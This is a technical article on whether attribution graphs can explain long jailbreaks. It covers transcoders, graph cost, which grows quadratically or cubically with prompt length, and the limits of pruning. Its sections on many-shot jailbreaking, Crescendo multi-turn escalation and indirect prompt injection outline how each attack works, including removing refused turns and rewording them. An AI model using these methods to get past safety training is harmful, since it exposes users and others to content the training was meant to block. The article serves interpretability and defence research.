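# Attribution graphs for long-context and multi-turn jailbreaks: cost, pruning and what partial graphs show

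## What an attribution graph is, and what makes an attack long

An attribution graph is a map of the computation that led a language model to one output token on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the prompt's tokens, concepts that were active inside the model, and candidate outputs. Each edge gives the size of one node's direct effect on a later one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use these graphs to form hypotheses about why a model wrote what it wrote. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), extending work by Dunefsky and colleagues. Their case studies used short prompts, such as an unfinished acronym, a sum and a sentence about a basketball player.

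Many attacks on language models are long. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks fill tens of thousands of tokens, and others unfold over a whole conversation. Attackers also hide instructions in the documents and web pages that a model reads while it works for someone else. Whether a graph can explain such an attack depends partly on how researchers build the graph and partly on where in the context the attack takes effect.

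### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it carries a vector of numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and each layer adds its output to it.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head has a QK computation, which sets how strongly one position reads from each earlier position, and an OV computation, which sets what the head copies from there. The MLP works on one position at a time and applies a nonlinear transformation to that position's vector. Normalisation steps also rescale the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher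 logit means a more probable next token.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

Individual MLP neurons are poor units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a learned direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features by learning to reconstruct the model's activations from a small number of active features. The SAE shows what the model represents at a given point, but not how the model gets from one representation to the next.

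A transcoder comes closer to the computation because it is a separate network that researchers train to imitate an MLP's input-output behaviour with sparse features. It takes the MLP's input vector x and computes feature activations a = JumpReLU(W_enc x), where JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. A second matrix turns the active features into a prediction of the MLP's output. Training penalises the squared error of that prediction. It also penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any token. In a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues prefer, each feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

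Transcoders imitate a model's MLPs imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's deployed models. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had a lower error, about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. When they replaced the small model's MLPs with this transcoder's features, the most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because they had excluded tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence.

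Training also takes a lot of compute, but it is done once per model rather than once per prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate roughly 210 hours on an H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Most work outside Anthropic has used small models. The open-source Circuit Tracer library supports Gemma-2-2B, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B, according to a joint review of replications by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. They found that cross-layer transcoders generally beat simpler per-layer transcoders, but not dramatically.

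### From features to a graph

Matching the original model on half of the next tokens is not enough to explain a particular prompt faithfully, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, valid only for that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators. They then replace the MLPs with transcoder features, hold the recorded quantities fixed, and add back the part of the MLP's output that the features failed to reconstruct at each layer and position.

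The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The match is built in, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators makes the steps between one feature's output and another's input linear, meaning they involve only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold at each feature. A researcher can therefore split a feature's input into separate contributions that add up to the total.

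The researcher next picks an output token to explain. The graph has four types of node:

- feature nodes, each for one feature at one token position, so that a feature active on fifty tokens yields fifty nodes;
- embedding nodes for the tokens of the prompt;
- error nodes for the parts of activations that the features fail to reconstruct, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones;
- output nodes for the logits of likely next tokens.

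The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is its linear effect on the target's pre-activation, meaning the target's value before the threshold. The effect w adds up every route from s to t that runs through attention heads and the residual stream without passing through another feature. Embedding and error nodes have no separate activation, and their vectors enter the calculation directly. The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation. (Ameisen and colleagues print this sum with w where their own definition of an edge calls for A.)

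This example uses invented names and numbers. A model receives a question about opening a lock, framed as part of a school lesson. The target is a "dangerous request" feature at the last position, with a threshold of 1.0.

| Source node | Activation | Linear effect on target | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lock" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "school lesson" feature | 3.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| embedding of the last token | – | – | 0.3 |
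| error node | – | – | 0.4 |
| **Sum (pre-activation of target)** | | | **1.5** |

The sum exceeds the threshold, so the target is active at 1.5. If its linear effect on the logit of a refusing token is 0.8, the edge to that logit is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

The 0.5 in the first row depends on a fixed attention weight. Suppose the "lock" feature sits several tokens back and reaches the last position through one attention head. If the head gives it an attention weight of 0.25, and its effect at full attention would be 2.0, then its effect in the graph is 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5. The graph treats the 0.25 as given, so it shows what the head copied but not why the head read from that position.

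To get the numbers, the researcher runs a backward pass from the target through the frozen model, the same kind of gradient calculation that training uses. One pass gives the linear effect of every earlier node on that target. A full graph needs a pass for every active feature and for the outputs, which is why long prompts are a problem. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph to its most influential part before they read it.

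For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote that word's first letter in the right place, and these feed a "say DAG" feature. The graph shows almost no influence from "National" on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

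Such a reading is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features, the features for "say DA" weakened, as expected from the graph. They also removed features one at a time across 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. Agreement was much worse for effects many layers downstream of a change. These results are decent support for using graphs to pick out candidates, but they are also a reason not to accept a long chain of edges without testing it.

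A graph is also a record of a single run. Lindsey and colleagues call graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds in general. Likewise, a graph of one successful jailbreak should describe only that prompt, so a claim about the whole class of attack would need many graphs or other evidence.

### Many-shot jailbreaks

A many-shot jailbreak fills the context with example dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and ends with the attacker's real request. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used a model with no harmlessness training to generate hundreds of these question-and-answer pairs, called "shots". They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as one conversation and sent it as a single query. On Claude 2.0 the attack failed entirely with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. On a set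 of questions about malign personality traits, around 128 shots were enough for every model they tested.

Anil and colleagues tested these prompts at lengths of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful replies did not level off. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) rebuilt the attack to compare it with their own. Their version had 128 examples and came to 33,000 tokens, including the task. That is roughly 260 tokens per example, so a single example is longer than a whole prompt in the acronym and arithmetic case studies.

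The decisive information is spread thinly over the examples. Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-probability of the harmful reply, which falls as the attack gets stronger, and found that on average it follows a power law in the number of shots n:

C n^(−α) + K,

with constants C, α and K that depend on the model and task. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same relationship for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model whose internals anyone can inspect. A curve of this shape leaves little for any single example to do. With an invented exponent of 0.5 and K set to zero, taking away one of 128 examples raises the quantity by about 0.4%. The law describes averages, so some examples in a given prompt could still matter much more than others.

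The variety of the examples also matters, and it is a property of the whole set rather than of any single example. Anil and colleagues targeted requests about deception using examples from other topics. Examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples drawn from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception.

The content of the examples may not explain why a many-shot attack succeeds. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues ran attacks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that context length was the main factor in success. They found that repeated examples, and even random dummy text, could get past safety training. If length is also the main factor for a given model, a graph that traces the reply to particular harmful examples may be accurate about those edges and still miss the main cause.

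### Multi-turn escalation

In multi-turn escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless question and moves towards the harmful request over several turns. Russinovich and colleagues introduced the best-known form, Crescendo. Each new message builds on the model's last reply, often by referring to it, so the model's text supplies most of the objectionable material. If the model refuses, the attacker removes the refused message from the conversation and tries another wording.

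Researchers usually state the length of these attacks in turns. Russinovich and colleagues capped their automated version at ten rounds, and one short example needed three. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) also allows ten turns, while *PsychoPass* (2026) allows eight, each with one user message and one assistant message. If we assume 300 to 500 tokens per turn, eight to ten turns make roughly 2,400 to 5,000 tokens, or more if the model writes long answers.

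The attack's effect builds up over the turns, which Russinovich and colleagues tested on LLaMA-2 70b. Their three-message attack aimed to make the model write a paragraph containing a swear word. It asked a broad historical question, then a narrower one about the word, and then requested a paragraph using "it". As a proxy for compliance, they compared the probabilities that the reply would begin with "Sure" and with "I", the usual start of this model's refusals. The final request succeeded with 99.9% probability when both earlier messages were in place, and with 17.3% probability without the first message. When the final request named the word instead of referring back to it, the probability of success fell below 1%.

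They then fed in the model's last reply one sentence at a time before the final request. The probability of success rose as they added sentences, and the fourth sentence contributed the most. But the probability still rose to 100% when they deleted that sentence, and deleting other influential sentences gave similar results.

This result comes from one mild task on one older model, measured on the first word of the reply, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it suggests a difficulty for attribution. Several parts of a context can each be enough to produce the same result, so removing one may change nothing even if it has a strong edge in the graph.

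### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. The attacker never talks to the model. An ordinary user asks for a summary or a search, the application retrieves the text containing the planted instruction, and the model may follow it because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. The harm often differs from that of a jailbreak, because the planted instruction may ask for something ordinary, like sending an email, that the user never wanted.

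Agents, which are models that call tools in a loop, are the most exposed. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests them with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and places the injections inside data that the tools return. Its tasks involve up to 7,000 tokens of data, another 4,000 tokens of tool descriptions and as many as 18 tool calls. The two token maxima add up to 11,000 before the agent has written anything. *MINE* (2026) tests length in a more controlled way. It stretches 694 short question-answering samples to an average of 4,032 words and keeps matched short versions, so researchers can separate the effect of length from that of the question.

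In an injection attack, the decisive text is a short span in a long transcript, and nearly everything around it is innocent. This should make the attack the easiest of the three to locate in the input, but its effects inside the model may be more spread out. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes edits to a Qwen model's internal state at a single position, meant to stop the model from acting on an injection. In runs that had reached at least their third step, the attack still succeeded 38.6% of the time after an edit at layer 20 and 84.1% after an edit at layer 24. In runs at their first step, the rate stayed near 25%. Across all 96 runs, extending the layer-24 edit to the entire tool output lowered the success rate from 54.2% to 32.3%. In longer runs, the later layers plausibly draw on more of the tool output than the one edited position, but the experiment does not identify which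 components do this.

### What an investigator would want to know

An attribution graph can help an investigator find which part of the context mattered in a successful attack. Each token and feature node has a position, so the investigator can trace influence from the output back to a turn, an example or a tool result. The part that mattered might be a single sentence in an injection, whereas every part of a many-shot prompt may contribute a little. In that case, a list of the strongest nodes would give a false impression of precision.

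The investigator also wants to know which concepts the context acted through. An injection might work because the model represents the planted text as a request from its user, or because it represents the text as coming from another source and complies anyway. These failures call for different defences, and the labels on the features along the path could help distinguish them. However, Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are so prevalent that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

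The hardest of these questions for the method is why the model did not refuse (or, with an injection, why it did not treat the planted text as mere data), since a default graph contains only active features. In the lock example, if the activation of the "school lesson" feature rises from 3.0 to 5.0, its edge to the "dangerous request" feature becomes −2.0. That feature's pre-activation drops to 0.7, below its threshold, and its node disappears from the graph along with its edge to the refusal. The graph therefore doesn't show the suppression that explains the outcome.

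Ameisen and colleagues met this problem when studying why models make up facts, because the relevant features, those for "can't answer", had been switched off. They found those features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about the basketball player Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active in at least one of the two. An investigator can do the same with an attack by comparing it with a version that the model refuses, then adding the missing refusal features to the graph by hand.

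That comparison is cleaner for some attacks than for others. An injected transcript and its harmless version can differ by one span. Removing the first turns of a Crescendo conversation makes it a different conversation, because the model's later replies depended on those turns. A 256-shot prompt and a 5-shot prompt differ by 251 examples, or around 65,000 tokens at roughly 260 per example, and any feature active on those tokens could be part of the explanation.

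Each graph explains one output token, and a harmful reply may run to hundreds, so the choice of token also matters. The first word is a natural target when it separates compliance from refusal, as "Sure" and "I" did for LLaMA-2 70b. For an agent, the decisive token may instead be the name of a tool or the address in an email, many steps after the model read the injection.

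## How graph size and computing cost grow with prompt length

With current tools, a graph of a short prompt takes seconds or minutes to compute. A longer prompt adds nodes, and each node also takes more computation to trace, so the total computation grows faster than the prompt length. For the long attacks described above, computing a full graph is infeasible on ordinary research hardware.

### Where the growth comes from

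Let n be the number of tokens in a prompt and k the average number of features active on each token, counted over all layers. The full graph then has F = kn feature nodes. Assuming k doesn't change with prompt length, doubling the number of tokens doubles the number of feature nodes. The graph also has one embedding node per token and one error node per token in each layer. In a model with 30 layers and 235 active features per token, these would add 31 nodes per token, or about 13% of the number of feature nodes.

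Edges connect pairs of nodes, so their possible number grows with F². A prompt twice as long has four times as many possible edges.

Each target node needs its own backward pass. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built their graphs of the Qwen-3 models this way in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using the Circuit Tracer library. Ameisen and colleagues say that the computation needed for a graph grows linearly with the number of active features, and that backward passes through the model account for most of it.

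That rule counts passes, but a pass also costs more on a longer prompt because the gradient has to reach every earlier position. We can write the cost of one pass as

c₁n + c₂n².

The first term covers the matrix multiplications that the attention heads' OV computation needs at each position. The second covers the frozen attention patterns, which link each position to all the earlier ones. A full graph needs about kn passes, so the total is

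kn(c₁n + c₂n²) = kc₁n² + kc₂n³.

The total cost is therefore at least quadratic in prompt length, and it approaches cubic once the attention term dominates. By a rough count of multiplications, the two terms are equal at around 8,000 tokens for a model whose residual stream and combined attention heads are each 2,048 numbers wide. That falls to around 4,000 tokens if the software doesn't skip the half of each attention pattern that refers to future positions. Multi-turn attacks and agent transcripts can already be that long.

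Ranking the nodes can be worse still. To measure each node's influence on the output over all paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and put them in a matrix A. They then compute

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. This equals A + A² + A³ and so on, so it covers paths of every length. Inverting a dense matrix with F rows takes on the order of F³ operations, which means that doubling the prompt multiplies the work by eight. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, use attribution graphs to predict whether lines of generated code are correct. They call matrix inversion intractable for large feature spaces and describe scoring all the features with a single backward pass from the output instead.

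The cubic step seems avoidable even when computing the original influence scores. Every edge leads to a later layer, so a path can have at most one edge per layer, plus one for the output. A researcher who only needs influence on the output can multiply A by the vector of output weights, then keep multiplying the result by A for about as many rounds as there are layers. Each round takes on the order of F² operations. But A has to be computed first, which takes a backward pass for every feature.

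### A worked estimate

The figures in the table are calculated, not measured. They apply an average of 235 active features per token, taken from the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, to four prompt lengths. They assume a full graph and a dense matrix with 4 bytes for every pair of feature nodes, and exclude other node types. The tracing column includes only the quadratic term, so it gives the minimum growth.

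| Tokens | Feature nodes | Dense matrix | Tracing cost, relative to 50 tokens | Inversion cost, relative to 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11,750 | 0.55 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 235,000 | 221 GB | 400 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.35 million | 22 TB | 40,000 | 8 million |
| 100,000 | 23.5 million | 2.2 PB | 4 million | 8 billion |

An attribution graph would fill the 80 GB of memory on an H100 at about 600 tokens, even with no room set aside for the model. That is a little over two examples of a many-shot attack, at roughly 260 tokens each. The graph for a 5,000-token Crescendo conversation would have about 1.2 million feature nodes and need 5.5 TB. The graph for the 33,000-token many-shot prompt that Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt would have 7.8 million nodes and need about 240 TB.

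These numbers depend heavily on the transcoder. The largest one for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 88 active features per token, which would make the matrix about seven times smaller and fill the same H100 at around 1,600 tokens. Per-layer transcoders tend to make the matrix larger. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) points out that similar features often appear in several layers, so one concept can take up several nodes. A sparser transcoder allows somewhat longer prompts, but the matrix still grows quadratically with prompt length.

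The counts are also for graphs that do not explain the attention patterns. Explaining them would require scoring pairs of features for each attention link, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as a "quadratic explosion in complexity".

### What causality, sparse storage and offloading save

A dense matrix has space for many edges that can't exist, because an edge can only run from an earlier layer to a later one, and from a token to itself or a later token. If features are spread evenly over layers and positions, each of these rules removes about half of the pairs, so about a quarter remain. Software that stored only the permitted pairs would need about 55 GB at 1,000 tokens and 5.5 TB at 10,000. Cutting storage to a quarter only doubles the prompt length that fits in a given amount of memory.

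Sparse storage, which records only the nonzero entries of a matrix and their locations, could save much more. But it does little for an attribution graph unless researchers also set a cutoff for discarding weak edges, because attention weights are rarely exactly zero and so most permitted pairs have some edge, however small. If a researcher kept the 1,000 strongest incoming edges of each node and stored each edge in 8 bytes, a 10,000-token graph would take about 19 GB instead of 22 TB, and its size would grow only linearly with prompt length.

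Keeping only a fixed number of edges per node still requires the backward passes, because the software must compute all of a node's incoming edges before it can find the strongest. It may also work poorly for many-shot attacks. If a feature near the end of the prompt receives a little input from each of several hundred examples, its 1,000 strongest edges could make up a smaller share of its total input as the prompt gets longer.

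Offloading moves data from GPU memory to main memory or disk. This allows larger graphs on a given GPU, but moving the data takes extra time and doesn't reduce the number of passes. Disk space is also limited. Hanna and Ameisen recommend having 3 TB available for the models, transcoders and graphs in their study, and the dense matrix for one 10,000-token prompt would take up seven times that.

The frozen attention patterns need memory as well. In a model with 16 layers of 32 heads, each head's pattern has 100 million weights at 10,000 tokens, so storing all 512 patterns at 2 bytes per weight would take about 102 GB. The software could reduce this by leaving out the masked half, or by recomputing the patterns when it needs them, which takes more time. Discarding nodes doesn't help, because the memory needed for the patterns doesn't depend on how many features are in the graph.

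### What current tools do

In practice, researchers cap the number of feature nodes and keep prompts short instead of building full graphs of long prompts. Hanna and Ameisen limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes. They considered the rest unlikely to matter and found that graphs traced from many nodes fit poorly in memory. Another group, He et al., also used Circuit Tracer, on a single GPU, with a cap of 8,192 feature nodes and batches of 64. Both groups describe the cap as a setting they chose, so it isn't evidence of a hard limit in the library.

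At 235 active features per token, a cap of 7,500 nodes is enough for all the active features of only 32 tokens. The cap would admit 64% of the feature nodes for a 50-token prompt, 3.2% at 1,000 tokens, 0.3% at 10,000 and 0.03% at 100,000. A low share isn't necessarily a problem, since most features in a long prompt may be irrelevant to the output, but the choice of nodes matters more as the prompt grows.

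Capping the number of traced nodes stops the number of passes from growing with prompt length. Total computation then grows only as fast as the computation for a single pass, which is roughly linear at first. Memory use can also become linear. Keeping every incoming edge of 7,500 traced nodes at 10,000 tokens means storing 7,500 × 2.35 million values, or about 70 GB, which is large but possible. However, the software still has to estimate which nodes are influential before it has traced most of them, so the ranking is incomplete.

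He and colleagues also skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, to avoid what they call excessively long contexts. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is about 140 tokens, or roughly half of one many-shot example. Their model was also small, with 2 billion parameters. They built one graph for each line of code, and their datasets had almost 8,000 lines, so the time per graph mattered a great deal. They name computing overhead as the main limitation of their approach and suggest tracing only the critical points in the code. An investigator who wanted to explain every token of a long harmful reply would likewise have to build a graph for each token.

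Hanna and Ameisen report run times ranging from seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Their prompts were one or two short sentences or a rhyming couplet. The experiments needed at least 40 GB of GPU memory and took about one GPU-day on a 140 GB card. These modest requirements make attribution graphs practical for short prompts on open models of moderate size.

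The same timings allow a crude estimate for a long prompt. At 7,500 nodes per minute, each node takes 8 milliseconds. A full graph of a 10,000-token prompt, with 2.35 million nodes, would then take about five hours if each pass took no longer than on a short prompt. If the time per pass instead grew in proportion to prompt length, starting from prompts of about 25 tokens, the graph would take nearly three months. The real figure is probably between the two, because a pass over a short prompt leaves much of a GPU idle.

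Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used only 260 short text sequences to evaluate their attribution graphs, citing the expense of generating graphs. They ran this evaluation on the 18-layer research model, not on Claude.

### Training costs are separate

None of this includes the compute needed to train the transcoder, which doesn't depend on graph length. The earlier estimates of 210 and 3,844 H100-hours are for two Gemma 2 models. Ameisen and colleagues assume 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens for the 2-billion-parameter model, and 5 million features and 3 billion tokens for the 9-billion-parameter model, which helps explain why the larger model needs about 18 times as many H100-hours when it has only 4.5 times as many parameters. Their largest run for Claude 3.5 Haiku used around 16 billion tokens.

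The two estimates come from a count of operations and an assumed hardware efficiency of 50%. In an actual run, Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about 1 million in total, using 300 million tokens. It took 17 hours on eight H100s, which is 136 H100-hours. Scaling down the 210-hour estimate by the number of features and tokens gives only about 33 hours, even before accounting for the Llama model's smaller size. Real training may therefore take several times more GPU time than estimated, at least outside a large company with highly tuned software.

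Storage is another obstacle. Training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP for hundreds of millions of tokens, and saving these once is faster than recomputing them each time. For the Llama run, the saved activations would have taken about 20 TB. Draye and colleagues cut this to around 4 TB by storing the numbers at lower precision and compressing them.

Cross-layer transcoders are also bigger than per-layer ones. With the same number of features, they have more decoder parameters by a factor of about half the model's number of layers, or roughly eight times as many in a 16-layer model. But Ameisen and colleagues found that they performed as well as per-layer transcoders or better for the same training budget, because they needed fewer features.

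If researchers make 1,000 graphs with a transcoder that took 210 hours to train, the training adds about 13 minutes to each. For someone who wants to explain a single attack on a model with no public transcoder, training will probably take far longer than making the graph. Draye and colleagues trained on ordinary web text, and a transcoder trained that way may reconstruct activations less accurately deep inside a long conversation. Fixing this would require further training on long conversations.

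### Tracing neurons instead of features

Researchers can avoid this training by using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues expected even graphs of raw neurons to yield useful insights. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated system on this idea and applied it mainly to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters.

Their method leaves the model's forward pass unchanged and alters only the backward pass. It treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number, blocks gradients through the QK computation, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations together. The target is the sum of the five highest output logits. Each neuron then gets the score

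activation of the neuron × gradient of the target with respect to that neuron.

One backward pass from the target gives the gradients for every neuron at every position. The method keeps only neurons that score above 0.5% of the target and computes edges between them. Computing the edges takes the most compute, and the amount depends on how many neurons pass the threshold and only indirectly on prompt length. Because the neurons are part of the original model, there are no reconstruction errors, and the graph contains only tokens, neurons and logits.

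The method needs the threshold because neurons are seldom zero, as Hanna and Ameisen note, so a full neuron graph would have far more nodes than a feature graph of the same prompt. Individual neurons are also harder to interpret than features, so Arora and colleagues group them automatically and have language models describe each group. They also cite their earlier finding that circuits made of MLP neurons are about as sparse as those made of SAE features. If that holds generally, the threshold discards less than one might expect.

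The system is fast on short prompts. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts in about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly nine GPU-seconds per prompt. This isn't clearly faster than the seconds to minutes that Hanna and Ameisen report, and the models, prompts and hardware differ. The gain in model size is clearer. Because they didn't have to train or load a transcoder, Arora and colleagues could also trace Qwen3 32B, which is more than twice as large as the biggest model in Hanna and Ameisen's graphs.

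There is much less evidence about long prompts. *ADAG* measures runtime and memory on one-sentence questions about US state capitals. Some of its speed comes from processing several prompts at once and splitting a dataset across GPUs, neither of which helps with a single long prompt. The scoring pass also has to cover the whole context, so the compute it needs grows with length in the same way as for any other backward pass.

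Arora and colleagues' results suggest that tracing each neuron back only through the nearest tokens, as a shortcut, would lose a lot. They measured how much of a neuron's activation came from each earlier token in text of up to 128 tokens, ignoring the marker at the start of the text. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, and later layers relied increasingly on text further back. Many-shot prompts are much longer than 128 tokens, so the experiment can't show how far back these dependencies go.

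The threshold may be a problem for many-shot attacks. Suppose that 128 examples contribute equally to the target and together account for all of it. Each example then contributes 0.78%. If two neurons split that equally, each scores 0.39% and drops out of the graph. With 256 examples, even a single neuron carrying an example's whole contribution would score 0.39% and drop out.

Neurons near the end of the prompt that combine many examples could still pass the threshold. *ADAG* calculates how much each input token contributes to each neuron that passes, which could help an investigator see where in the prompt the effect came from. But the steps between the examples and those neurons would be missing. Lowering the threshold would restore some of these steps, but there would be more neurons to trace.

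## What pruning and partial construction keep and lose

The standard pruning algorithm for attribution graphs uses a cumulative cutoff, whereas Arora and colleagues use a fixed threshold. The standard algorithm keeps the strongest nodes until they account for a set share of the total influence, so it keeps more nodes when influence is spread out. But it needs a full graph, and for a long attack researchers can usually build only part of one.

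### From a full graph to a readable one

Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first, then edges. Both steps use the influence matrix B introduced above, in which a path's strength is the product of its normalised edge weights. A node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output tokens, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens.

In the invented lock example, the absolute values of the edges into the "dangerous request" feature add up to 3.9, so the edge of 2.0 from "lock" supplies 51% of the input and the edge of −1.2 from "school lesson" supplies 31%. Suppose that "dangerous request" supplies 60% of the input to the graph's only output, the logit of a refusing token. The influence of "lock" along this path is then 0.6 × 0.51, or about 0.31, and that of "school lesson" is about 0.18.

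"School lesson" gets a positive score even though it works against the refusal, because the score uses absolute values. This suits the study of jailbreaks, where investigators most want to keep the features that suppress a refusal. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero. In this example, that variant would leave "school lesson" with no influence, and pruning would remove it. Using absolute values keeps the feature, but the investigator has to check the original edge to see whether the feature supports or suppresses the refusal.

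The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then recalculates influence on the smaller graph and scores each edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of the node it leads to. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues picked both thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. The 80% also corresponds only loosely to a share of the model's behaviour, because a path through three features adds to the score of all three.

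The trade-off between pruning and completeness is shown on one short acronym prompt. The scoring counts removed nodes as errors, so harsher pruning lowers completeness.

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Increasing the graph from 27 to 55 nodes raises completeness by 12 points. The next 82 nodes add 13 points, and the 99 after that add only 4. On this prompt, at least, a small number of nodes account for most of the explanation.

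The default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, though the exact figures depend on prompt length. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Much harsher pruning can still preserve a mechanism that runs through a few strong features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) pruned graphs from the small open model Gemma-2-2B at a threshold of 0.4, leaving roughly 40 to 80 nodes in each. The graphs came from 100 questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for the intermediate step (here, Texas) survived in 99 of the 100 graphs. These questions are a favourable case, because earlier studies had found that models often solve them through one identifiable concept.

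### Building only part of the graph

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe an adaptive algorithm that avoids building the full graph. It starts from the output nodes and computes their incoming edges. It then repeats three steps:

1. estimate the influence of every node found so far, counting unexplored nodes as errors;
2. pick the k most influential nodes that it has not yet explored;
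3. run a backward pass from each of them, which adds their incoming edges to the graph.

The algorithm stops once it has explored a set number of nodes.

Like an error node, an unexplored node has outgoing edges but no known inputs, so the influence estimates include only paths that run entirely through explored nodes. Each estimate is therefore a lower bound on the node's influence in the full graph and can only rise as exploration continues.

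When a few strong paths lead to the output, the algorithm should find them quickly and skip the rest. It can go wrong when a node acts through many weak intermediate nodes, because the estimate of that node's influence stays low until the algorithm has explored them. A large unexplored remainder lowers the completeness score, which gives some warning. But a low score could mean that the algorithm left out either scattered noise or a coherent mechanism made of many small pieces.

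### Influence spread over many examples

In an invented case, the graph for a many-shot prompt has five nodes that each hold 12% of the influence and 200 nodes, one per example dialogue, that each hold 0.2%. The five strong nodes hold 60% in total and the dialogues hold 40%. A researcher who keeps the top 20 nodes gets all five strong ones but only 15 of the dialogues, which together hold 3% of the original influence. The attack then appears to come from five features.

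| What the researcher keeps | Nodes | Total influence | Influence of examples | Examples' share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 205 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Top 95% of influence | 180 | 95 | 35 | 37% |
| Top 80% of influence | 105 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Top 20 nodes | 20 | 63 | 3 | 5% |

The default 80% cutoff does better than the cap, but it still removes half of the examples while keeping all the strong nodes. The 100 examples it keeps are an arbitrary selection, since all the examples have the same score. Someone who studies the kept examples to find out what made them effective could easily see a meaningless pattern.

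A fixed cap also works less well as the attack gets longer. If 400 examples shared the same 40 points equally, the 15 that fit under the cap would hold 1.5 of those points. Real caps are much larger (Hanna and Ameisen's study used 7,500 feature nodes), but real examples also have far more than one node each. At 235 active features per token, a 260-token example has about 61,000 active features.

In a real attack, some of the strong nodes may be features near the end of the prompt that combine information from the examples. The pruned graph would then show the last steps of the mechanism correctly but lose most of the inputs to those steps.

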